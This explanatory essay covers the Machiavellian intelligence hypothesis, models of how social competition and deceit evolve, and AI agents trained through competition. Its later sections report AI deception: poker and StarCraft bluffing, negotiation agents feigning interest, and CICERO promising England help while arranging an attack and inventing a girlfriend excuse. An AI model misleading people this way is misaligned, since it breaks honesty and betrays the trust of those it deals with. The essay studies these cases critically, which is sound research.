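- The most sophisticated assumed that the animal was itself trying to predict the keeper, and used this assumption to work out its next choice.

The last of these algorithms has a simple form of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Devaine and colleagues wanted to know whether the animals had it too.

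The animals did reasonably well against the preset sequence but tended to lose to both deceptive opponents, which human adults had beaten in an earlier experiment. Since wins and losses revealed little about how the animals were thinking, the researchers compared each sequence of choices with the predictions of different learning strategies. Species with larger brains were more likely to show a strategy compatible with a rudimentary theory of mind. Group size mattered much less. Devaine and colleagues had chosen species in which brain size and group size were only weakly correlated, so they could distinguish the effect of one from that of the other.

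Species with larger brains also lost more often, possibly because they better understood others' aims and took the keeper, who normally fed them, for a partner. An animal that believes the keeper is trying to give it food has good reason to repeat its choices so that the keeper can predict them. But the keeper was cheating, and could exploit this predictability.

In the alternative to the Machiavellian account, which Devaine and colleagues call scaffolding, general intelligence evolves first, for whatever reason, and the ability to read other minds builds on it. Their results favour this view, while the lemur results favour a direct effect of group life. Both could be right if general capacity matters most across primates as different as lemurs and gorillas, and social habits matter more among lemurs, whose brains are more alike. Neither experiment included enough species to settle the question.

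### Learning from others instead of outwitting them

Humphrey had observed that an animal with good techniques to copy needs less inventiveness of its own. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, copying itself takes intelligence. Esther Herrmann and colleagues proposed this hypothesis for humans in 2007, after giving the same tests to young children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at physical problems, such as judging space and quantity, but clearly better at social ones, including learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans had evolved special skills for taking part in a culture.

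This account also involves a ratchet. Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* that a population that learns socially accumulates useful knowledge, such as how to make tools or which foods to eat. The more knowledge there is, the more an individual gains from a brain that can acquire and store it, and better learners add to that knowledge. Understanding other minds helps because a learner who grasps what a teacher is trying to do can copy the parts that matter. The Machiavellian account instead explains this ability by its usefulness for outmanoeuvring people.

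Baimel and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other in a game with 280 children in Vancouver, aged roughly three to seven. In the game, one player divides four stickers between two baskets, a second player picks a basket, and the first player keeps the other basket. Each child watched two adults play three rounds and then took the first adult's place against the same opponent. Some children saw an even split, while others saw a split of three and one, after which the opponent either selfishly took the three or nicely took the one. A control group could not see the stickers being divided.

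A strategist should split the stickers evenly against the selfish opponent, which earns two instead of one, and unevenly against the nice one, which earns three. In the first round, 62 per cent of the control group split the stickers evenly, compared with 91 per cent of children who had seen an even split and 28 per cent of those who had seen an uneven one. This last figure was the same whether the opponent had been selfish or nice. The children were copying the adult and largely ignoring what they had learned about their opponent. Four rounds of experience changed their choices only slightly.

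The adult had also taken some pointless actions, such as tapping each sticker twice. Children who did better on tests of understanding other minds copied fewer of these actions, as the cultural hypothesis predicts. No measure of this understanding reliably predicted whether a child made the choice that earned the most stickers.

The game considerably favoured copying, because an adult had just shown the children how to play and four-year-olds have good reason to think that adults demonstrate the right way to do things. Baimel and colleagues also tested a narrow version of the Machiavellian hypothesis, which leaves out the management of coalitions. They expect people to manipulate one another once they have learned the local rules, so children who copy at first may still become manipulative later. The experiment is better evidence of how young children use their social intelligence than of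 why human ancestors evolved it.

Dunbar and Shultz object that cultural learning, like inventive foraging, is concentrated in a few species and so cannot explain brain size differences across all primates. They add that human ancestors made the same tools for very long periods, and that the tools did not change in step with the growth of the skull. These objections weaken culture as a general explanation for primates more than as an explanation for later changes in the human lineage.

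### The standing of steps 1 and 2

Dunbar and Shultz, among the leading defenders of a social explanation of primate intelligence, reject the version in step 1, in which competition drove its evolution. They question why any animal would stay in a group whose members exploit it. Exploiters could find enough victims in casual herds. Hoofed mammals gather in large numbers on rich pasture, but they have neither the cunning nor the large brains that the hypothesis would predict. Dunbar and Shultz suspect that Machiavellian behaviour results from living in large groups and would break them up if left unchecked.

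Their objection is strong against the narrow reading of the hypothesis. It is weaker against Humphrey's account, in which the difficulty comes from the mixture of cooperation and rivalry, but on that account rivalry alone is not the explanation. Some of the evidence supports cooperation more directly. Gibbons live in pairs and have larger brains than expected for such tiny groups, although Whiten and Byrne received no reports of deception among them. Among hoofed mammals, monogamous species have larger brains than promiscuous ones, even though the males do not help rear the young. Dunbar and Shultz take this as a sign that coordinating closely with one partner is itself demanding.

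Step 1 is therefore plausible only in a weakened form. Social life probably contributed to primate intelligence, along with diet, but comparisons based on group size cannot show how much of the social contribution came from competition, because a larger group contains more allies and more animals to learn from as well as more rivals. Researchers have since used mathematical models to estimate how much each factor contributed.

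The evidence for step 2, that competition also produced deceit and status-seeking, is thinner. Byrne and Corp showed that primates with a larger neocortex deceive more, as one would expect if deceit is one use of a general talent for social learning. In humans, even that talent need not have come from rivalry. In *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche*, Moser, Buckner and colleagues (2023) found in ethnographic records that people in 145 of 326 societies used false signals to lure or approach prey. A Chukchi hunter in Siberia, for instance, would put on a sealskin hat and scratch the ice with a seal's claws until he was close enough to throw a harpoon. The comparison of male rank and mating measured what high rank brings, not how much the animals want it. Whether the wish to dominate comes from social life at all is a separate dispute.

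## Mathematical models of the social arms race, 2006–2018

Humphrey used only words to describe his evolutionary ratchet, in which each generation faces cleverer rivals. Comparisons between living species cannot show this process at work because they capture a single moment in evolution. A mathematical model can at least show whether the argument is coherent. Modelers must specify what animals inherit, what they gain by winning, and what disadvantages a large brain brings. They can then calculate whether brains grow over generations, how fast, and where the growth stops.

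### Rivalry for mates

*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) simulates groups of 50 to 150 individuals in which males compete for females. Each individual inherits genes for two traits. Learning ability, on a scale from 0 to 1, determines how easily the brain acquires a new social strategy. Cerebral capacity determines roughly how many strategies it can hold, up to a preset ceiling of 16, 32 or 64. Both traits lower the chance of surviving to adulthood, because large brains use a lot of energy and make birth more dangerous.

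A strategy might be a deception, a way of forming alliances or anything else that helps a male win contests with other males. Males occasionally invent a strategy, learn others from their companions and forget some, but they do not inherit strategies genetically. Each strategy has a value in contests and a level of complexity. More complex strategies are harder to learn but tend to be more valuable.

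A male's total score, $m$, is the sum of the values of the strategies he knows. The probability that male $i$ beats male $j$ is

$$p(i,j)=\frac{e^{\gamma[m(i)-m(j)]}}{1+e^{\gamma[m(i)-m(j)]}}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much an advantage counts. Only the difference between the scores matters. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, a male who is 2 points ahead wins about 73 per cent of the time, whether the scores are 3 and 1 or 13 and 11. A trick that both males know helps neither of them. The rewards are also steep. If the most successful male can have ten times the matings of a male who wins half his contests, a male who wins three-quarters of them has nearly four times as many.

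The simulation moves forward one event at a time. When a female gives birth, the program picks a father at random, favouring males with more mating success. The child receives a shuffled mix of its parents' genes, with an occasional mutation, and its chance of survival depends on its brain. Between births, strategies spread from male to male, so they change much faster than genes.

Every run began with animals that had no strategies, no ability to learn them and no capacity to store them, and almost nothing changed for thousands of generations. A larger brain was a disadvantage to an animal that could learn but not store what it learned, and capacity was just as useless without learning ability. The race started only when both traits happened to occur together for long enough that animals learned something useful from one another. After that, any increase in either trait let a male learn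 more strategies and win more matings. Gavrilets and Vose call this runaway phase a "cognitive explosion".

They estimate that the whole process takes 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or 230,000 to 460,000 years if a generation lasts 23 years. This estimate includes both the wait before abilities begin to rise and the rise itself. With realistic settings, the wait alone lasted 5,000 to 25,000 generations, so some runs exceeded the overall estimate. Substantial abilities then evolved within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations. Larger populations and more genes per trait shortened the wait most, because they supplied more mutations.

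Learning ability eventually stopped rising because larger brains reduced survival. In one set of runs, it levelled off at about a third of its maximum. Cerebral capacity rose almost to the ceiling the modellers had set, so their choice of ceiling partly determined where the race ended. They also assumed the effect on survival instead of measuring it, and the effect was fairly mild. By their formula, an animal with the highest possible values of both traits still has a 78 per cent chance of reaching adulthood. Reducing the rewards of winning made less difference than one might expect. When the modellers cut the maximum mating success from 20 to 5, average capacity fell from 57.0 to 47.5 out of a possible 64.

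The strategies became simpler as the brains grew because simple strategies, though they gave their owners less of an advantage, were easier to learn and spread faster. The arms race therefore produced brains that held many simple strategies, unlike the chess-like planning Humphrey had in mind.

Gavrilets and Vose tested whether the Machiavellian hypothesis was plausible, and did not claim to show that human brains evolved in this way. Their results make step 1, the claim that social competition drove intelligence, more credible as a possibility. But they left out finding food, cooperation, and competition among females, so they could not compare the effects of these with that of rivalry. The model does not support the idea that competition breeds a desire for status, because its males compete from the start and the genes that evolve affect only how much they can learn.

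### When deceit pays

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, asked when a cheat does better by hiding its cheating. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can pay a cost $c$ to give the other a larger benefit $b$. Both do better if both help than if neither does, but each does best by accepting help and giving none. Every player has one of three fixed strategies:

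- A conditional cooperator tries to help only partners who also help.
- An open cheat never helps and does not hide it.
- A deceiver never helps either, but pays a cost $d$ to conceal this, for instance by cheating only when nobody is watching or by lying about its past behaviour.

Conditional cooperators make mistakes, and help open cheats in a proportion $s$ of their encounters. A deceiver's concealment works with probability $q$. When it fails, the cooperator may still help by mistake, so deceivers receive help in a proportion $q+s-qs$ of encounters. If conditional cooperators make up a share $x$ of the population, the average payoffs per round are

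$$\text{open cheat: } bsx \qquad\qquad \text{deceiver: } b(q+s-qs)x-d$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that the deceiver does better than the open cheat when

$$bq(1-s)x>d$$

The left side is the value of the extra help that deception obtains, and the right side is what deception costs.

As an example with invented payoffs, suppose that when one player helps another, the receiver gains 10 points and the giver loses 4, that a deceiver loses 1 point by deceiving, and that conditional cooperators mistakenly help open cheats 20 per cent of the time.

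| Invented case | Deceiver's average | Open cheat's average |
|---|---|---|
| Half the population cooperates; deception works 75% of the time | 10 × 0.80 × 0.5 − 1 = 3.0 | 10 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Half the population cooperates; deception works 10% of the time | 10 × 0.28 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.4 | 10 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| A tenth of the population cooperates; deception works 75% of the time | 10 × 0.80 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.2 | 10 × 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.2 |

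When half the population cooperates, deception is better than open cheating if it works more than 25 per cent of the time. Open cheating becomes the better strategy when detection improves, as the second row shows. The same happens when cooperators are scarce, because the deceiver still bears the burden of lying but finds few partners to exploit.

To follow the population over time, McNally and Jackson used the replicator equation,

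$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i(\pi_i-\bar{\pi})$$

where $x_i$ is the share of the population with strategy $i$, $\pi_i$ is that strategy's payoff and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average payoff of the whole population. Strategies that earn more than the average spread, and the others decline. In the first row of the table, suppose that deceivers and open cheats each make up a quarter of the population. Conditional cooperators then earn 2 points, which is also the population average. At that moment they hold steady while deceivers replace open cheats. As deceivers multiply, cooperators are helping more partners who give nothing back, and they start to decline.

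If deception always works equally well, deceivers cannot last. Either it works too rarely for them to spread among cooperators, or they spread until they destroy cooperation. Open cheats then take over, because they spend no resources on deception that no longer brings any benefit.

Deceivers can persist if cooperators get better at spotting deception as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson represented this by setting $q$ equal to one minus the deceivers' share of the population. With the invented payoffs above, the population can settle at about 43 per cent conditional cooperators and 57 per cent deceivers. In general, deceivers are more common in such a mixture when helping reduces the helper's payoff by a lot relative to the benefit it provides, and deceiving reduces the deceiver's payoff only a little.

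This complicates step 2, the claim that social competition produced deceit. In the model, deceit benefits the deceiver only because others cooperate and refuse to help known cheats. Among animals that never help one another, a deceiver would have nothing to gain. Deceit still requires a conflict of interests, since a player who wanted its partner to do well would have no reason to cheat. The model therefore favours deceit in mixed-motive settings, where players' interests partly conflict but a player can gain from others' trust.

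McNally and Jackson looked for the same pattern in 24 primate species. They gave each species one point for forming coalitions, one for sharing food and one for helping to rear others' young. Species with higher scores had more reports of tactical deception, after adjustments for shared ancestry, neocortex size and how much researchers had studied each species. The result held with and without observations of captive animals. Neocortex size had no significant effect in this analysis, although Byrne and Corp had found that it predicted deception. With only 24 species, the effects of cooperation and neocortex size may be hard to separate.

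The evidence is also weak because most of the reports are anecdotes and the scores record only whether a species cooperates in a certain way, not how often. McNally and Jackson call the result initial support for their idea. The result also seems to conflict with Whiten and Byrne's expectation that monkeys living in close, monogamous families would seldom deceive. Both could be right if an animal that spends its life with one partner is hard to fool.

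### Fitting the human brain

A model may show how an arms race could enlarge brains but still produce brains much larger or smaller than human ones. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) therefore used estimates of how much energy brain tissue consumes to work out which mixture of challenges would produce a human-sized brain and body.

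They modelled females only. Each has three kinds of tissue: brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. As she grows, she divides her energy among them, and energy spent on one is not available for the others. The brain is expensive, but it learns and remembers skills that help her to obtain more energy. She uses these skills in four kinds of challenge:

- ecological, such as finding food alone;
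- cooperative, such as finding food with a partner;
- competition between individuals, in which she tries to outdo another female;
- competition between groups, in which two females face another two.

Leaving aside the food that a mother provides, the chance of success at a challenge is

$$\frac{\text{competence}}{\text{competence}+\text{difficulty}}$$

Competence increases with skill. The difficulty of ecological and cooperative challenges is fixed, but the difficulty of a competitive challenge equals the rival's competence. Suppose competence and difficulty both start at 1, giving a 50 per cent chance of success. Doubling competence against a fixed difficulty raises the chance to 67 per cent. If the rival's competence also doubles, the chance stays at 50 per cent, although both rivals now have to feed a larger brain.

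For each mixture of challenges, González-Forero and Gardner assumed that everyone followed the same growth schedule and calculated which schedule would give a rare mutant the most offspring in that population. They made this schedule the new norm and repeated the calculation until no alternative did better, without simulating successive generations. They then compared the resulting adults with real women.

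The best match came from about 60 per cent ecological challenges, 30 per cent cooperative ones, 10 per cent competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals. It produced a brain of 1.28 kilograms, close to the real average of about 1.3. Only the ecological challenges made the brain larger in this scenario. The percentages are shares of the challenges that individuals face, and do not mean that cooperation caused 30 per cent of human brain size. Replacing ecological challenges with cooperative ones made the brain smaller, because a female could rely on her partner's skills instead of acquiring her own. Competition between groups generally had the same effect.

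The effect of competition between individuals depended on how quickly the benefits of learning diminished. If they diminished slowly, competition produced larger brains on bodies that were too small to be human. If they diminished quickly, brains shrank as well. When competition was more frequent, brain and body growth could collapse, because getting energy from large-brained rivals became so difficult that females did better to stop growing and reproduce early. *The human brain from ecology and seemingly culture*, an account by one of the modellers, describes the failure of the social hypotheses as a surprise.

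However, the method favored the ecological explanation. Nine of the model's settings, including the energy needed to learn a skill, had no precise measured values. González-Forero and Gardner chose values within a reasonable range so that the model reproduced human growth well when individuals faced only ecological challenges, and kept these values when they added social challenges. A fairer comparison would have adjusted the values separately for each mixture of challenges.

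McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, praised the method and considered ecology clearly the best explanation within the model. But he noted that some predictions were sensitive to details, such as exactly how skill affects reproduction, and that the model left out culture. Brains of human size evolved only if the benefits of learning diminished slowly, and González-Forero and Gardner suggested that culture might have made this possible by giving young people a growing stock of knowledge to learn from. McElreath considered this link speculative. He added that a model of human brains has no clear implications for intelligence in other species, which limits its relevance to a hypothesis about primates in general.

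The later model's best fit included almost no competition between individuals, but this does not refute Gavrilets and Vose, who modelled a different contest. Their males competed for mates, and the race did not affect how much food anyone had. The females in the later model competed for the energy they needed to grow, so an energy-intensive race could stop them from growing at all. The later model also made cooperation unusually easy, since partners simply combined their skills, so it cannot test Dunbar and Shultz's argument that coordinating with a partner is itself demanding. Its result is better evidence against a simple arms race over food than against the whole Machiavellian hypothesis.

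### Brain growth as a by-product

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) kept the same account of growth and energy but modelled evolution step by step. It started with a population whose brains and bodies were like those of australopithecines, the small-brained relatives of early humans. In each step, a rare mutation slightly changed how much energy a growing female put into a tissue at a given age, and the mutation spread if it increased her expected number of offspring. Under the challenges that had best fitted modern humans, the adult brain evolved from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms.

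This version explains the brain's growth differently. Survival is constant, and fertility depends directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Selection therefore acts directly on follicles but not on the brain. The brain grew because mutations that enlarged it tended to increase the number of follicles later in life. Difficult ecological challenges and slowly diminishing benefits of learning created this link. González-Forero concludes that the human brain could have evolved as a by-product of selection for fertility.

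González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, concede that the lack of direct selection on the brain is perhaps trivial in hindsight, because it follows from their assumptions about survival and fertility. The larger brain is still useful, even as a by-product. Its skills bring in energy, and early in the simulated expansion it indirectly increased the number of offspring.

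González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the model with fossils and found that it reproduces the final brain and body sizes of six human species well, but gets some of the paths to those sizes wrong. The simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size too early, and the brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before settling. The model also implies that early humans obtained most of their food cooperatively and later ones mostly alone, which seems to conflict with observation. If the ancestors are small-bodied, the brain can disappear under the same mixture of challenges that otherwise produces a human one. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the model's answer relatively uncertain and propose testing many variants against the fossil data.

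Other researchers have read the evidence on human brains the opposite way. *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, published in 2015, calls the support for ecological explanations relatively weak. It reports that climate and parasites were associated with skull capacity, but population density mattered much more. These findings are correlations, so they leave the same uncertainty about causes as the primate comparisons. The models make their causal assumptions explicit, but their results depend on them.

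### Conditions for an arms race

Although the models disagree about the human brain, together they suggest four conditions for a social arms race, which researchers can look for in AI training as well as in primates:

1. Individuals must differ in ways that their successors inherit. In Gavrilets and Vose's simulations, the race could not begin until mutations had supplied both learning ability and capacity, and a larger supply of mutations brought it forward.
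2. Individuals must meet repeatedly, or have some other way to learn about one another. McNally and Jackson's cooperators need information about a partner's past or intentions before they can refuse to help a cheat. If they had none, open cheats would receive as much help as deceivers, and concealment would be a waste of effort. Gavrilets and Vose's males also need enough contact to learn each other's strategies.
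3. Rewards must depend on doing better than others. When a rival's improvement reduces the value of one's own skill, there is a reason to keep improving. Against a fixed difficulty, such as a termite mound, skill can still pay, but nobody else's progress makes the task harder.
4. The costs of greater intelligence must be tolerable. In González-Forero's model, a kilogram of brain takes about ten times as much energy to maintain as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue, and intense competition can make growing one unprofitable. Gavrilets and Vose assumed milder costs, and their race continued until capacity was close to its ceiling.

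These conditions allow a race in social skill, but they do not determine which skills evolve. In McNally and Jackson's model, deceit also requires cooperators worth exploiting and detection poor enough for lying to benefit the liar. If detection is good, the same pressure could favour reliable partners, since conditional cooperators gain more from each other than cheats gain from them.

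## AI researchers use social competition to train agents, 2017–2024

AI researchers can create most of these conditions on purpose. They choose who plays whom, how often and what counts as winning, and a computer can run more than a hundred million games in a day and a half. Most researchers who tried this wanted capable agents, and when their agents also learned to mislead others, it was usually a by-product.

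### Why a lone agent stops learning

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind imagine a one-player version of the board game Go. The player puts black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player adds white stones that block the black ones, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

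Once an agent alone in a virtual maze has mastered it, its designers must build another to keep it learning. Leibo and colleagues call this the "problem problem". They argue that living things escaped it because each species' innovations change the conditions that others face. For example, early photosynthesising organisms produced the oxygen that many later organisms depended on.

Rivals can keep an agent learning. The agent has to learn both a strategy, such as attacking, and the movements that carry it out. When a rival changes its strategy, movements that used to earn reward stop working, so the agent learns new ones, which give the rival a reason to change again. In reinforcement learning, an agent normally has to compromise between repeating its best-known action, which discovers nothing, and experimenting, which wastes effort. With rivals, an agent that only pursues reward still meets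 new situations, and this is how an autocurriculum arises.

Leibo and colleagues cite Humphrey's 1976 paper as an example of an autocurriculum in human evolution, turning an explanation of primate intelligence into a suggestion for building agents. In summarizing the paper, they describe a need to manipulate others to climb a dominance hierarchy but leave out the role Humphrey gave to cooperation.

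However, they treat cooperation as a second source of new problems. People who share a fishery each benefit from catching more than their share, and the stock may collapse. A rule against overfishing would help, but someone has to enforce it, and everyone would prefer to leave that work to others. If the group hires guards, it has to watch the guards. Each solution creates another problem, even with no rival outside the group.

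### Hide-and-seek

The best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum came from OpenAI. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had one to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 time steps, and for the first 96 the seekers could not move and nobody scored. After that, the hiders received +1 when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

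Six strategies appeared, each a response to the one before:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them to make a shelter.
3. After another 75 million, seekers moved a ramp up to the shelter and jumped in.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there.
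5. After 380 million games in total, seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter. The simulation made this possible because an agent could propel itself while gripping the box beneath it.
6. Hiders locked every box before building their shelter.

Seekers had little use for a ramp until the hiders built a shelter, so the hiders' success created the problem that the seekers solved next. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last.

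The researchers also trained agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved boxes a lot when the researchers defined "unfamiliar" by the boxes' positions alone, but much less when the definition covered everything an agent could observe. Competition directed the agents towards useful objects without the researchers having to specify which objects mattered.

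The skills did not transfer well to other tasks. Baker and colleagues trained hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks in the same simulated world. On three of them, such as locking a box and returning to the starting point, the agents did slightly better than agents trained from scratch or first trained to seek novelty. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seekers at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Hiders do something similar in every game, yet the hide-and-seek agents learned the task slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch and reached the same final score. These tests measured skills rather than dispositions, but they are a reason not to assume that what agents learn from rivalry will carry over, as step 4 of the argument requires.

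The experiment supports the idea that competition can produce complex skills from a simple reward, but it is a poor model of primate politics. The two teams' interests were exactly opposed, so neither could gain by winning the other's trust, and individuals had no lasting relationships. Teammates had identical interests. Hiders often fetched separate boxes for a shared shelter, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more boxes during the preparation phase than a single hider did.

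### Hiding food and feigning interest

Agents with opposed interests can still deceive each other if each knows something the other does not. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, give two examples. Pluribus, a poker program, bluffed people into giving up their hands, and AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game *StarCraft II*, sent troops towards places it was not going to attack. Neither tactic requires the trust that McNally and Jackson's deceivers exploit. A bluff can work even on poker players who expect bluffing, because they cannot see their opponent's cards.

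A much simpler system learned to conceal information. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, simulated 100 groups of ten robots in a square arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and robots could tell them apart only at very close range. A robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. The robots could also emit blue light, which the others could see. The highest-scoring fifth of the robots supplied the genes for the next generation, with mutations and mixing, over 500 generations. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times.

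At first the robots flashed blue at random. As they evolved to find the food and stay there, more blue light came from that part of the arena, and other robots evolved to move towards it. This was bad for the robots already feeding, because only eight of the ten could fit around the food and they sometimes pushed one another away. Robots that stayed dark near food therefore scored higher. The blue light carried the most information about the food's location in generation 16 and far less by generation 46.

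The robots never completely stopped lighting up near food. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent never did so, but 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. As more robots concealed food, blue light became a less reliable guide to it, and fewer robots followed the light. A robot that lit up near food therefore lost less by doing so, which weakened the pressure to hide, and the population settled into an equilibrium.

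The experiment shows clearly that competition over food can favour concealment, but each robot's behaviour depended on only 33 artificial genes. In a comment on related robot experiments, *After 150 years of watching* points out that functionally deceptive behaviour can emerge at low levels of complexity, so deception alone is not a good basis for comparing minds. A population can therefore evolve to mislead without evolving much intelligence, which means that steps 1 and 2 of the argument do not always occur together.

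The bargaining agents that Lewis and colleagues trained in 2017 misled people with words. In one negotiation, an agent had to divide four books, two hats and a ball with a person. The hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and everything else was worth nothing. It first offered the person the ball and asked for the rest. When the person refused, it said it needed the hats and offered the books as well as the ball. The person accepted and scored 6, while the agent scored the maximum of 10. Asking for four books it had no use for made the agent's later offer look like a concession, though one could also call the first offer a high opening bid.

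Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases of such feigned interest, but not how often it occurred. The people whose negotiations the agent first imitated were generally honest, so imitation is unlikely to be the main cause. Reinforcement learning may not be the only other cause, because the agent in the example also planned ahead. Before each message, it generated ten candidates, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the candidate with the best expected score. An agent that plans this way can bluff even if training has not made bluffing a habit.

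The agent also learned to bargain too hard. The version with both training and planning averaged 8.3 points against a copy that only imitated people, which averaged 4.2. It averaged 4.6 against real people, who averaged 4.2, and only 57 per cent of its negotiations with them ended in a deal, compared with 77 per cent of the imitator's. The imitator tended to give in when the agent repeated a demand, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The training partner was fixed, so there was no autocurriculum either. A partner that was also learning might have stopped believing the agent's claims.

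Researchers have since applied such training mainly to large language models, sometimes in the same bargaining game. The agents in *IB-RL* (2026) receive the game's rules as written instructions, along with the advice that a moderate deal is better than none.

### CICERO and the dispute over its honesty

*Diplomacy* is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power just before the First World War, compete for territory. Before each set of moves, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. No promise is binding. Players need allies to advance, but each wants to win alone. The game resembles the coalitions at Arnhem more than hide-and-seek does, because players face the same rivals for a whole game and have reason to remember who helped them.

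*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes CICERO, an agent built by Meta. Over 40 online games, CICERO averaged 25.8 per cent of the available score, more than double the 12.4 per cent averaged by its 82 human opponents, who were not told they were facing an AI.

Self-play was not enough to produce such an agent. In a finite game between two players with opposed interests, suitable self-play methods lead to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. There is no such guarantee when players need allies, because copies of an agent may settle on conventions that people do not share. The researchers had already seen a self-play agent master a two-player version of *Diplomacy* and then do badly among several people, even without any messages. CICERO's planner therefore assumed that each player $i$ maximises

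$$U_i=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda D_{KL}(\pi_i\|\tau_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each move the player might make, $\pi_{-i}$ does the same for the other players, and $u_i$ is the result the player can expect. The last term is a penalty for departing from human play. $\tau_i$ gives the probabilities according to a model that imitates people, $D_{KL}$ measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose people choose equally often between two moves. Choosing one of them 90 per cent of the time instead incurs a penalty of about $0.37\lambda$, so the change is worthwhile only if it improves the expected result by more than that. The same penalty kept CICERO close to human play during self-play training.

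A separate language model, trained on messages from human games, wrote CICERO's messages. It based them on the planner's current moves, so a promise should match the plan at the time. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the result as "largely honest and helpful", but a filter removed messages likely to harm CICERO's position, for example by revealing an attack. The planner also updated its planned moves whenever CICERO sent or received a message, and gave only a small weight to keeping them consistent with the conversation. CICERO could therefore make a promise that matched its plan and break it a few minutes later.

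Park and colleagues examined the game records and called CICERO "an expert liar". In one game, CICERO was playing France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then promised England help if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another case, after going offline for ten minutes, CICERO told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. According to Live Science's *'Master of deception'*, Park also said that Meta had "failed to train its AI to win honestly".

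Mike Lewis, who worked on CICERO and the earlier bargaining agents, defended the design by saying that CICERO was "designed to never intentionally backstab", but that "sometimes it changes its mind" (quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun, *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*). Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind cannot explain the promise to England, because CICERO had already arranged the attack when it made the promise.

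Their reply is partly convincing, but there is another possible explanation besides planned deception. CICERO's language model sometimes wrote messages that contradicted the plan, and in a test, the filter meant to catch such messages detected 65 per cent of them. The reassurance to England could have been a message the filter missed, written because human players in that position often say such things. The girlfriend story also looks more like an imitation of human excuses than a product of rivalry. If so, both are deceit learned from human text, which step 3 of the argument does not cover.

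Estimating how often CICERO misled people also requires more than a few striking cases. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games between CICERO and people who knew that an AI was playing. They used software to compare promised moves with actual moves, and detected a broken promise in 0.76 per cent of CICERO's messages to people, 1.2 per cent of people's messages to CICERO and 1.5 per cent of people's messages to one another. Yet people judged 14.4 per cent of CICERO's messages to be lies, compared with only 7.1 per cent of other people's messages. People were poor judges of lying, and caught only five of the lies that they told one another.

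Only about half of the broken promises the software flagged were real, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones. Because it looked for promises about particular moves, it could also miss a false offer of alliance. The comparison is therefore rough, especially for the kind of betrayal that most concerned Park and colleagues.

Deceit also seems unlikely to explain CICERO's success. CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but persuaded people to change their moves in only 10.9 per cent of its attempts, about half the rate people achieved with one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of CICERO. The most useful kind of message gained a player only about 0.2 of a territory more than random messages did, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 territories. Messages might matter more against people, but CICERO seems to have won mainly through tactics.

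The claim that CICERO would never intentionally backstab describes its design better than its behaviour, because it broke promises and said false things despite its designers' efforts. But going by the available figures, it seems to have broken promises less often than people did, so calling it an "expert liar" is an exaggeration. CICERO is also weak evidence about what competition does by itself, because its designers trained it on human conversations and tried to suppress dishonesty.

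### Why competition alone was not enough

None of these systems became generally intelligent. The hide-and-seek agents learned the six strategies that the game's boxes and ramps allowed, and Baker and colleagues thought the game as designed was unlikely to produce a seventh.

An autocurriculum can also cycle through the same strategies without making the agents any better. If one player of rock-paper-scissors favours rock, a rival learns to play paper, the first player switches to scissors, and the rival switches to rock. Leibo and colleagues note that self-play can cycle in the same way when an agent forgets how to beat its earlier versions, and that successful methods therefore use a varied collection of past opponents. In games with few strategies, they expect agents to approach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Go and chess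 have so many possible strategies that self-play kept finding new ones.

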